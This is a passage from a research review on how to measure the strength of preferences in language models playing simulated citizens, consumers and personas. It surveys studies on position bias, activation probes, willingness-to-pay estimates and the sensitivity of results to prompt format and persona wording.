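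The indifference account would also be less plausible if position decided between outcomes with very different fitted utilities, or if a model kept choosing by position when it could answer "no preference". The evidence so far is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that position bias is concentrated where two options are close in utility, as both explanations predict. *GYROval* cites work in which the bias attaches mainly to the label, such as the letter "A", and reports that it persists when the prompt explains that the order is random or when the model reasons first. These findings suggest that the bias is more a habit than a signal of indifference.

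*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) provides further evidence of a habit. In its experiment, models chose between texts written by people and texts written by language models. In two runs of the same comparison on one day, GPT-3.5 chose the text shown first 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A learned signal of indifference should be steadier than that, at least if the texts were the same in both runs, although GPT-3.5 is a very old model.

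The measured strength of a preference can depend heavily on which of the two explanations is accepted. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against human ones, position decided its answer on 72% of the items. It chose its own text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where both orders gave the same answer. The 63% figure is the better measure of its preference if the model was indifferent about the other items, but it is too low if position was hiding a preference.

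Position decided only 26% of the items when Llama judged descriptions by other models. This made its preference for its own text look 19.5 percentage points weaker than its preference for theirs. When the study excluded the items decided by position, its preference for its own text looked 1.9 points stronger. Llama's result isn't a general rule, because across the four models in this comparison, position decided about the same share of items whether or not the text was the judge's own. But if the electrician's answers depend on position more than the teacher's, averaging across orders will shrink the electrician's intensities more, and the averaged data will not show why.

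### Separate utilities for each persona

Mazeika and colleagues did not include personas in their robustness tests, but they did fit utilities to simulated politicians. The correlations between these utilities ranged from 0.98, for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump. A single line of persona prompt can therefore greatly change the pattern of preferences. The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have equally strong preferences.

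In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to carry out. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. The model answered as its usual self, which they call the Assistant, and as six personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

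Each persona's utilities came from a separate Thurstonian model. The highest correlation between two personas' utilities was 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, for the slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" gave utilities that correlated at 0.975 with the Assistant's on a sample of 200 tasks, so measurement error doesn't explain the low correlations between personas. But the persona prompts state preferences outright (the slacker's includes "Effort is your enemy"), so census-style profiles would probably produce much smaller differences.

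Before comparing the personas' preferences by topic, Gilg and colleagues standardised each persona's utilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They needed some such adjustment because each fit has its own arbitrary zero and unit. They can then say that the mathematician favours maths over fiction by more than the Assistant does, relative to the spread of each persona's utilities. But standardising also gives the slacker and the mathematician the same overall intensity, even if one of them cares less about everything.

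*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* instead fixes the noise at 1 for every item and lets the gaps vary. A respondent who chooses one item over another 84% of the time then has a gap of about 1.4, and one who does so 98% of the time has a gap of about 2.9. The gaps preserve differences in overall preference strength, but they also reflect how consistently each respondent answers.

### A common readout from the model's activations

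Since one model plays all the personas, a researcher might look for a common unit inside it. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the utilities fitted to the Assistant's choices:

> predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations after the model has read a task, *w* is a list of fitted weights, and *b* is a constant. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the Assistant's fitted utilities at 0.87.

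They then applied the same probe while the model played the other personas. If the probe could only detect what the Assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated at about −0.15 with that persona's utilities. The actual correlation was 0.24. They also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on all the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Training one probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. The personas therefore seem to share some of the model's internal representation of preference.

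Because *w* and *b* are the same for every persona, the probe puts all personas' scores on one scale. Gilg and colleagues applied it to 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks that the model had apparently already carried out. On average, the harmful task scored 4.52 points below the harmless one for the Assistant and 1.15 points above it for the evil persona. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the evil persona's preference for harm is about a quarter as strong as the Assistant's preference against it.

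A comparison that Gilg and colleagues ran for another purpose gives a reason to doubt this reading. They trained a second probe on an embedding model, which represents the meaning of the text, and applied it to the same conversations. It scored harmful tasks 3.23 points below harmless ones for the Assistant and 1.01 below for the evil persona. The difference shrank by more than two thirds but didn't reverse. Adding the evil persona's prompt to the text can therefore compress the scores on its own, which may explain some of the compression in the first probe. A persona prompt could also stretch a readout by making the activations larger overall, without changing any preference.

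The correlations can't show whether the unit is the same for different personas, and even the pattern of utilities carries over only partly. A correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first persona's utilities (0.67) than with the second's (0.43). When Gilg and colleagues turned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist by retraining it rather than prompting it, the predictions of a probe trained on the ordinary model had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities.

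The probe might provide a unit in another way. Gilg and colleagues added its direction to Gemma's activations for task A and subtracted it from those for task B. On average across the six personas, the strongest steering made the model choose A about 95% of the time, and reversing the signs lowered this to about 5%. A researcher could measure the strength of a preference by the amount of steering needed to bring the choice to 50–50. Unlike a choice frequency, this amount wouldn't depend on how noisy the persona's answers are.

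However, the same push may change preference more in one persona than in another. When Gilg and colleagues pushed up only one of two harmless tasks, the Assistant chose it about half the time, while the evil persona chose it more than 70% of the time. The method also barely worked on Qwen-3.5-122B. To turn either the readout or the push into a common unit, researchers would need cases where they already know that two personas care equally, and nobody has supplied these.

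### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

People who care more about a cause tend to give up more for it, so survey researchers can check how strongly people say they care against what they will give up. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried a similar check on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices very well, with an average accuracy of 0.944. In the three areas that involved saving lives, the models almost always valued saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

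Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. This outcome came from the top third of that model's own utilities in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without being shown what the sponsor would fund.

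| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% (95% interval 48.7–53.6) |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, although the judges could clearly tell when a model had responded to an appeal for effort. The size of the utility gap made no detectable difference either. Each extra point multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but it did not rise steadily across the lower tenths.

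A reader of *do llms have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers train these models to write well whatever the circumstances, which might hide any effect of their preferences. The reply was that the models weren't already doing their best. The appeal for effort easily beat the baseline prompt, while preferred outcomes gave no improvement over it. This answers the worry that the models had no room to improve, but training could still have broken an earlier link between preference and effort. Testing models that have had only the initial training on text, as the reader suggested, would help to decide this.

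Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has desires that motivate it. This matters less for a simulated citizen, because the electrician's utilities are supposed to predict how a person in Ohio feels, and they can do that accurately even if they don't motivate the model.

Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's writing improved when the prompt called it "world-class" but not when its preferred outcome was at stake. This weakens one possible check on intensity, in which a researcher asks each simulated citizen to write to a senator about the carbon tax and treats better letters as a sign of stronger feeling. The quality of the letters might depend more on how the persona prompt describes the citizen's abilities than on how much the citizen cares. This remains a guess, because Zhou and Ackerman tested models without citizen personas.

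### Estimating noise separately from preference

If a fitted gap mixes strength of preference with steadiness of choice, one remedy is to estimate both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) does this for three open-weight models playing three economic games. In each game, a model repeatedly chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how much to contribute to a shared fund. The choice affected its own earnings, a partner's earnings and an environmental score.

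The method gives each player preference weights for money, equality and the environment, and a further number for how much the partner's money counts. These determine the value of each action. A separate parameter, precision (β), determines how closely the choices follow the values:

> *P*(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The player chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the best action when β is very large. Other parameters account for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and lapses, which are random choices made regardless of the stakes.

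Varying the stakes can separate lapses from weak preferences. Suppose the electrician chooses the carbon tax 73% of the time, and 88% of the time when the tax promises twice the benefit. The electrician rejects the tax less often when more is at stake, as we would expect from a weak preference. If the share instead stays at 95% however large the benefit, the electrician is probably answering at random a tenth of the time and choosing the tax in half of those cases. Correcting for these lapses would keep them from being mistaken for weak preferences.

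Precision is harder to separate from strength, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Abels and colleagues therefore require the sizes of the weights for money, equality and the environment to add up to 1. This gives each persona the same total amount of concern to divide, much as rescaling methods give everyone the same range. The estimates show whether a persona cares more about the environment than about money, but not whether it cares more about the environment than another persona does. They had to leave one of their 24 persona profiles out of the comparisons with intended weights, because it gives no weight to anything and its weights therefore can't add up to 1.

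The method recovers each persona's broad priorities. Across the 23 other profiles, the correlation between intended and estimated parameters ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and was 0.83 in a separate set of 15 preference tests, ten established and five new. Finer differences often disappeared from the estimates. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third had an average estimate of 0.47 in the games, and those meant to give it one half had 0.48. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in one game, 0.99 in another and 0.42 in the third.

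The results also differed between settings when the models had no persona prompt. In the preference tests, the models seemed to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in all three games they gave those earnings almost no weight.

Estimating preferences and noise together predicted new choices better than assuming each persona had exactly the preferences in its prompt, even when that alternative also let the noise vary. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and noise can explain the same choices. Their starting assumptions favour precise, far-sighted choices, so their method will tend to attribute ambiguous behaviour to preferences instead of errors.

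They also used one wording for each persona and one description for each game. A follow-up could reword both and fit a model that keeps each persona's weights the same across wordings but lets β vary. If that model predicted new choices as well as one whose weights could also change, the rewording would have changed only the overall scale of the persona's utility gaps. The data still couldn't show whether the persona cared more or answered more consistently.

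## Preferences expressed in money

Putting a price on one of the options lets a researcher separate a strong preference from steady answers. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks the electrician to choose between present taxes and a carbon tax that would cost the household a stated sum per year, and varies the sum. If the electrician gives the carbon tax a weight of *t* and each dollar a weight of *m*, then

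> log-odds of choosing the carbon tax = *b* × (*t* − *m* × cost)

Here *b* is the electrician's decisiveness. A larger *b* makes the answers steadier at most prices, but the electrician is always evenly split when the cost is *t*/*m* dollars, which is the electrician's willingness to pay for the tax. A rewording that only makes the answers steadier doesn't change this amount, because *b* cancels. Researchers can also ask for the amount directly. In *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), Choi, Park and colleagues had models name what each of 522 real Koreans would pay for a concert or an art exhibition.

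Money also seems to provide a single scale for comparing different citizens' preferences. If the electrician would pay $300 for the tax and the teacher $150, both amounts are at least in dollars.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

The marginal utility of money, *m*, usually falls as income rises, so people who would pay the same amount may not have equally strong preferences. How steeply *m* falls can change which policy ranks first.

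Suppose the electrician, whose household income is $74,000, would pay $200 a year to get the carbon tax, and a surgeon with five times that income would pay $600 a year to avoid it. In dollars, present taxes come out ahead by $400. The researcher could instead adjust each sum for the value of a dollar at that income. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the surgeon's $600 is equivalent to $120 for the electrician, and the carbon tax comes out ahead. If the value is inversely proportional to the square root of income, the $600 is equivalent to $268, and present taxes come out ahead. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the researcher cannot choose between them from the two answers alone.

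Language models can exaggerate how much different customers' preferences differ. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price and six features, and the researchers estimated the value of each feature from 240 choices. In one version, the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. In another, the user was on a business trip, and the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. GPT-4o's choices implied that access to the hotel club, which serves breakfast and evening cocktails, was worth 160 Hong Kong dollars to the student and 12,730 to the business traveller, although no room in the study cost more than 3,200. In an earlier study of real hotel guests, business travellers valued the same access at 513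 and leisure travellers at 411.

The business traveller's figure for breakfast and cocktails was 80 times the student's, probably because the prompt made the price almost irrelevant and dividing by a tiny *m* produced a huge sum. Gemini 3.1 Pro always booked the cheapest room for the student, so its choices couldn't be used to calculate a value for any feature. The two descriptions differ in more than who pays, but a model could respond to the household income in a census profile as strongly as GPT-4o responded to the company's generosity.

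### Two dollar questions that should agree

Ford and colleagues tested whether the answers to their two dollar questions, the most a person would pay for an item and the price change that would make two offers equally good, are consistent with each other. They put the questions to six models in separate prompts, with a short statement of the person's preferences, such as "Keeping the trip short is my main priority". They assumed that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. The answer about a pair of offers, A and B, should then follow from the answers about the two items:

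> change in B's price = (most they would pay for B − price of B) − (most they would pay for A − price of A)

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Flight A costs $220, and the model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $300 for it, which leaves a surplus of $80. Flight B costs $360, and the model's estimate is $400, which leaves $40. By this method, B's price would have to fall by $40 to make the offers equal. Suppose the model, when asked to compare the flights directly, answers that B's price would have to fall by only $10. Both methods rank flight A higher, but the strength of the preference differs by $30. If the model instead answers that B's price could rise by $20 before the offers were equal, the difference is $60, or 21% of the average price, and the second method ranks flight B higher.

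Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each model and collected 15 answers to each question. They also looked for the set of dollar values, one per item, that best reproduced all of a model's answers. They then measured the misfit, which is the typical error that remained, as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Answers disagree | Preferred offer reverses | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels |
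|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The first two columns of percentages count only differences too large for sampling error to explain. By that standard, the two routes gave different sizes for the preference in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, but different directions in only 2.1% to 12.5%. A study that recorded only which offer the person prefers would have missed most of the inconsistency.

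Qwen's answers vary more, which makes real disagreements harder to detect and probably explains why it looks the most consistent in the first column. Its misfit for flights is the largest of the six, but for two of the three flight customers the misfit was no larger than sampling noise could plausibly produce.

The high misfit for hotels is partly a product of the design. Each hotel fit had only three adjustable values, one per room, to match 23 answers, while each flight fit had 19 to match 38 answers and could therefore accommodate more inconsistency. But hotel answers were also less consistent in the direct comparisons, which involve no fitting. Depending on the model, the two routes differed by at least a quarter of the average price in 17% to 75% of hotel comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error. For flights and apartments, the share never exceeded 11%. The hotels ranged from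 half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so models may be less consistent when the options differ widely.

A model can also value a change differently when a researcher divides it into steps. Ford and colleagues compared the value a model placed on a large change, such as a much larger apartment, with the sum of the values it placed on smaller enlargements. The average discrepancy was between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price with two steps, depending on the model, and between 10.5% and 36.2% with sixteen. The test used only four such changes, but it suggests caution about policies that can be set at different levels. The electrician's value for a carbon tax of $80 a ton might depend on whether the researcher asks about the whole tax at once or in $10 steps.

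When comparing citizens, it matters whether the inconsistency is equally large for everyone. On flights, GPT-5.5's misfit was $8 for a customer who mainly wanted a low fare and $23 for one who mainly wanted a short trip. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, but the other three models did not. The effect of response format may depend on the persona. Alternatively, the customer who wants a short trip could see larger differences between flights, and the errors could grow in proportion.

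Subtracting the price from the value treats every dollar as equally important, however little money the person has left. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes wealth effects and tight budgets, so a person who is short of money might fail the test without being inconsistent. This probably doesn't explain the results as a whole, because monthly rents were by far the largest sums in the study and the apartment answers were among the most consistent. People also contradict themselves when they price things, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

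### Hotel bookings in four new formats

Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question, so their results show what happens when the question changes, not when its presentation does. In PriceBench, Kireyev kept the question and changed the presentation. The benchmark gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, built from the profiles of 179 real hotels in New York. Five models nearly always took the hotel listed first. For the others, Kireyev fitted a weight for price, a weight for guest reviews and weights for several other features, and converted the first two into dollars:

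> willingness to pay for one review point = (review weight / size of price weight) × $250

The price weight applies to the logarithm of the price, so a dollar matters less on an expensive room. Using $250 as the price gives the exchange rate for a typical room. Across the 20 models with well-estimated weights, an extra point on the ten-point review scale was worth between $68 and $1,071. In Kireyev's survey of research on real hotel prices and bookings, the human figure is no more than about $61.

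Kireyev then gave six of the models four new versions of the prompt. The first presented the hotels as structured data records, and the second listed the price before the other features. The third included an instruction to book for a value-conscious client, and the fourth let the model reason step by step before choosing. The table shows how much money a review point was worth in each version.

| Model | Original | Data records | Price first | Client persona | Step-by-step |
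|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

All six models preferred better reviews in every version. They also preferred lower prices, except that price had no clear effect on Phi-4 Mini when it read data records. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same across versions. The lowest rank correlation with the original prompt was 0.60 for the price weights and 0.70 for the dollar values, both with step-by-step reasoning.

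Kireyev concludes that the response format changes how sharply a model chooses, and the dollar values along with it, but not which way the model leans between price and quality. Kireyev presents this as an example of the distinction between scale and taste that Fiebig and colleagues describe. But a dollar value is the ratio of the weight a model puts on quality to the weight it puts on price, and sharpness multiplies both weights by the same amount, so it can't change the ratio. If the dollar values changed, the model's trade-off between price and quality changed too.

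In one case, putting the price first made GPT-5.4 Nano's choices less consistent without changing how it traded price against reviews. Its fitted price weight fell from 2.57 to 2.00 and its review weight from 4.74 to 3.72, both drops of about 22%. The dollar value of a review point barely moved, from $462 to $465, because it depends on the ratio of the two weights. A money measure of preference intensity should stay stable in this way when only consistency changes.

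The large changes in the table, by contrast, altered the weight of price relative to reviews. With the client persona, Gemma2 9B's price weight fell from 5.56 to 2.01, while its review weight rose slightly, from 1.56 to 1.73. Had the persona only made the model less decisive, the review weight would have fallen to about 0.56 and a review point would still have been worth $70. With step-by-step reasoning, Phi-4 Mini's price weight more than doubled and its review weight fell by more than two thirds. Scaling both weights by the same factor cannot raise one and lower the other. Kireyev's own appendix gives a better description of the effect of the persona and of step-by-step reasoning, which is that "the lean itself moves".

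The main conclusion is right if "lean" refers only to the signs of the weights. But almost anyone who reads the options will prefer a cheaper room and a better-reviewed one, other things being equal. Choosers differ in how much money they would give up for a given gain in quality, and that amount changed.

The client persona gives the model new information about whom it is booking for, so a different trade-off might be sensible. A *value-conscious* client made all six models put more weight on quality relative to price, which is a little surprising. Step-by-step reasoning adds no information about the guest, yet it lowered the value of a review point in all five models tested with it.

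The values changed by widely different factors across models, so comparisons between the models changed too. The client persona left Phi-4 Mini's value almost unchanged but tripled Gemma2 9B's, and step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-5.4 Mini's value by 17% and Phi-4 Mini's by 86%. Some comparisons reversed, such as that between Phi-4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Phi-4 Mini valued a review point at more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 Nano when it answered at once, and at about half as much after reasoning. A rank correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a reversal this large, partly because the original values were so far apart that most of the models kept their ranks.

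These differences are between models booking a room. They show that the effect of format on willingness to pay can depend on who is choosing, but they can't show how large that dependence is when one model takes on the personas of different citizens.

### Paraphrases and longer descriptions

Reusens and colleagues tested paraphrases of the options, but only when the prompt contained no information about the user. Across three paraphrases, the values implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices stayed fairly steady, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama 3.3 70B's varied most, with some features getting a negative value. Swapping the two rooms also changed the values of some features. It cut Llama's value for a harbour view from 511 to 193 Hong Kong dollars and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365, although GPT-4o's lower figure was not clearly different from zero. Gemini's changed little, from 264 to 241. Quoting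 prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars made less difference overall.

The length of a description had a large effect on all three models. When Reusens and colleagues removed the words about breakfast and cocktails, the value of club access fell by about half. When they added two sentences about sunsets and the boats of famous people, the value of the harbour view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. These edits changed the content as well as the length, since a club without a stated breakfast may be a worse club. Still, a similar effect could distort results when researchers describe a policy to simulated citizens. A carbon tax described with two sentences about its benefits may attract larger sums than one presented only by name, and the added sentences would presumably not raise the sums offered by citizens who oppose it.

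### Simulated consumers in 64 formats

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) comes closest to testing whether sums of money reliably distinguish personas. Four open-weight models chose between flights that cost $200 or $350 and took two or five hours. Mohammadi read the probability of each answer directly and estimated how many dollars each model would pay to save an hour. He made six small formatting changes, such as adding a blank line after the question or replacing a comma with a semicolon, which can be combined in 64 ways.

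The models answered under three personas. The first prompt said only "You are a consumer." The second described a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices before buying. The third added to that description an age, a job as an accountant and a habit of travelling a few times a year. The table gives the lowest and highest value of an hour across the 64 formats.

| Model | Consumer | Budget-conscious | Budget-conscious, with details |
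|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $49.5–56.1 | $28.9–33.3 | $33.6–38.3 |
| Muse Glimmer | $51.8–82.0 | $42.3–61.8 | $44.2–63.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $53.3–65.6 | $25.1–25.6 | $26.1–28.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $42.6–55.9 | $24.3–27.7 | $25.1–28.2 |

In three of the four models, the plain consumer would pay more than the budget-conscious one in every format, and the gap between them is much wider than the variation within either. This is the best evidence so far that a difference between personas can persist across formats. Adding the accountant's details makes a much smaller difference. The ranges for the two budget-conscious consumers are separate in only two models, and in none once Mohammadi also rephrased the personas. Where the ranges overlap, a researcher who used different formats for the two consumers could find that either would pay more. Their order may still be the same within every format,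 because a format that raises one value may also raise the other.

The dollar values also varied less than the choices themselves. On one pair of flights, adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 91.5% to 59.3%. Without a persona, the value the same model placed on an hour stayed between $46 and $55 across the 64 formats. The comparison is a little unfair, because the formats included at most one extra blank line and the dollar value is estimated from sixteen pairs of flights rather than one. Still, we would expect this result if much of the instability comes from shifts and stretches, which the ratio removes.

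These changes are mild. When Mohammadi also changed a few words, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", the range without a persona widened in all four models and nearly doubled in two. Asking the model to reason first, which had some of the largest effects in PriceBench, is a more drastic change than any of these. The figures come from only two prices and two travel times, so they are also a poor guide to what an hour would be worth on other flights.

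Even if the sum were perfectly stable, the wealth objection would still apply. With the original formatting, Gemma 4 31B would pay $59 to save an hour when prompted as a plain consumer and $25 when prompted as a budget-conscious one. Dollars per hour would be lower if the budget-conscious consumer minded a long flight less, but also if they minded it just as much and minded spending money more, which is what the description suggests.

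## Experiments that change the persona prompt

In Mohammadi's flight experiment, one version of the budget-conscious consumer was also an accountant who travels a few times a year. Those details added facts about the person, so the model could reasonably have put a different value on an hour. If the prompt had given the same facts in another order, or as an interview, a different value would have been an artefact.

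The variance test for personas and formats needs rewordings that keep the facts about the persona, because only then should the preference stay the same. Changing "occupation: electrician" to "he works as an electrician" is such a rewording, but raising the electrician's household income from $74,000 to $174,000 changes who the persona is. Many experiments on persona prompts add or remove facts, as the hotel-booking experiment did with its value-conscious client.

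### Adding facts about the persona

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona makes any difference in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They gave two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered with and without a description of a real American respondent, which covered up to eight characteristics such as age, education, occupation and religion. The comparison covers more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

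The personas brought no clear overall improvement. Llama's answers matched the respondent's 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen's matched 39.1% of the time without a persona and 39.8% with one. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%. A score that gives partial credit for near misses fell from 0.621 to 0.612 for Llama and stayed at 0.627 for Qwen. The scores hardly changed on most questions, but they changed much more on a few, such as one about confidence in the United Nations. One hypothesis that would fit this pattern, from *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), is that personas should help most on questions where people disagree, because elsewhere the model's default answer is already the best guess.

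These scores measure agreement with a person, so they can stay the same when the answers change. If a persona prompt shifts the electrician's answer from one point too low to one point too high, the score doesn't change, but the reported intensity rises by two points. Taday Morocho and colleagues also used only one wording of each persona and one answer per question, so their results can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of its wording.

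Larger models can react strongly to extra detail. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6 Sol answered eight policy questions as 640 simulated Koreans. One version of the prompt gave a full life story, and the other gave only sex, age, education and region. On seven questions, the share choosing a given position differed by at most 11 percentage points between the versions. On the eighth, which asked whether the government should promote renewable energy or recycling technology, 12% chose renewables with the life stories and 76% without them. At least 64% of the simulated citizens must have changed their answer, nearly all in the same direction, although their life stories differ.

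Adding invented details to personas can shift a whole simulated population in one direction. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, simulated voters in nine American states in the 2024 election. With only race, age and sex in the persona, GPT-4.1 predicted the winner correctly in eight states. When another model added details such as income, education and marital status, GPT-4.1 predicted only five correctly, and the simulated Democratic vote share rose in all nine.

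### Nine ways of describing the same group

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, come closer to holding the persona fixed. They reviewed the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found that these differ mainly in how they assign the role and how they convey the persona's demographic group. A prompt may assign the role by addressing the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), by asking it to imagine someone ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or by opening with an interview in which the persona has already stated her race and gender. It may convey the group with a plain description, with labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Combining these options gives nine prompt types.

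They tested all nine on five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The personas covered 15 groups, made by crossing five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies as each persona. They also answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, but only as eight of the groups, because the surveys lack data on nonbinary and Middle Eastern respondents.

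In the written tasks, Lutz and colleagues counted words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black women. Texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas contained the most of these words and were also the most alike. Names and interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models.

Some effects were specific to one group. When the prompt was of the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the same description came in an interview, it wrote all of them in English. For the other groups, the share was close to zero in both formats. This is a very large interaction between persona and format, although it affected language rather than preference. The direction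 of the effect depended on the model, since the interview raised the share from 2.8% to 12.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The word counts also show an interaction, because changing the format changed the spread between groups. Lowering every group's count by the same number would have left the spread the same. For self-descriptions by Llama-3.3-70B, the standard deviation between groups was about 14 words with a plain description and a direct role. Using names lowered it by about 6 words, and using an interview lowered it by about 5. A second phrasing of each template changed the spread by no more than one word in any model, which was not statistically significant. Similarly, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between four wordings of a general instruction to answer consistently. Ordinary paraphrasing of a persona prompt may therefore matter much less than changing its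 form.

On the survey questions, the prompt type made a modest difference. Lutz and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between each simulated group's answers and those of the real group. For OLMo-2-7B, the best-performing model, the distance averaged 0.14 for seven of the nine prompt types and 0.12 for the two that put a description or labelled categories in an interview. The distance varied more between groups, from 0.12 for Black personas to 0.16 for White men. When the prompt used labelled categories, switching from a direct role to an interview reduced the distance by 0.03 for White men and by 0.02 for Black, Asian and Hispanic women.

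A new format could produce such similar gains while strengthening one group's opinions and weakening another's. The distance measures how far a group's answers are from the human answers, but not whether they are too mild or too strong, so either change could reduce it by 0.02.

Model choice mattered more than prompt type. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were further from the human answers than random guesses, which had a distance of 0.25. Llama was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%. Llama also cast the votes in the simulated citizen assembly. If its probabilities are as extreme when it is prompted with census profiles, each simulated citizen would usually give the same answer all ten times a question was repeated, and those forced choices could not set an upper limit on the strength of the preference.

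Lutz and colleagues recommend using interviews and, with some caution, names in persona prompts. One reason for caution is that a name can change who the persona is. In their experiments, a surname common among Black Americans sometimes produced a French persona, such as a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. A name may also reduce stereotypes simply because it gives the model less information about the group.

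### False differences between two messages

Companies use simulated consumers in A/B tests, which compare advertisements or messages. Careful researchers try several paraphrases of each message so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe show that the usual statistical tests find differences that don't exist when researchers do this.

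Suppose that 50 personas respond to the same five paraphrases of message A and five of message B, and that the two messages are equally good. By chance, the paraphrases of A are slightly more appealing, and 40 of the 50 personas say yes to A more often. A sign test counts how many personas lean each way and assumes that they do so independently. Under that assumption, a split this uneven would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 times, so the difference looks real. But the personas' responses aren't independent, because they all read the same ten paraphrases, and adding more personas makes the error worse.

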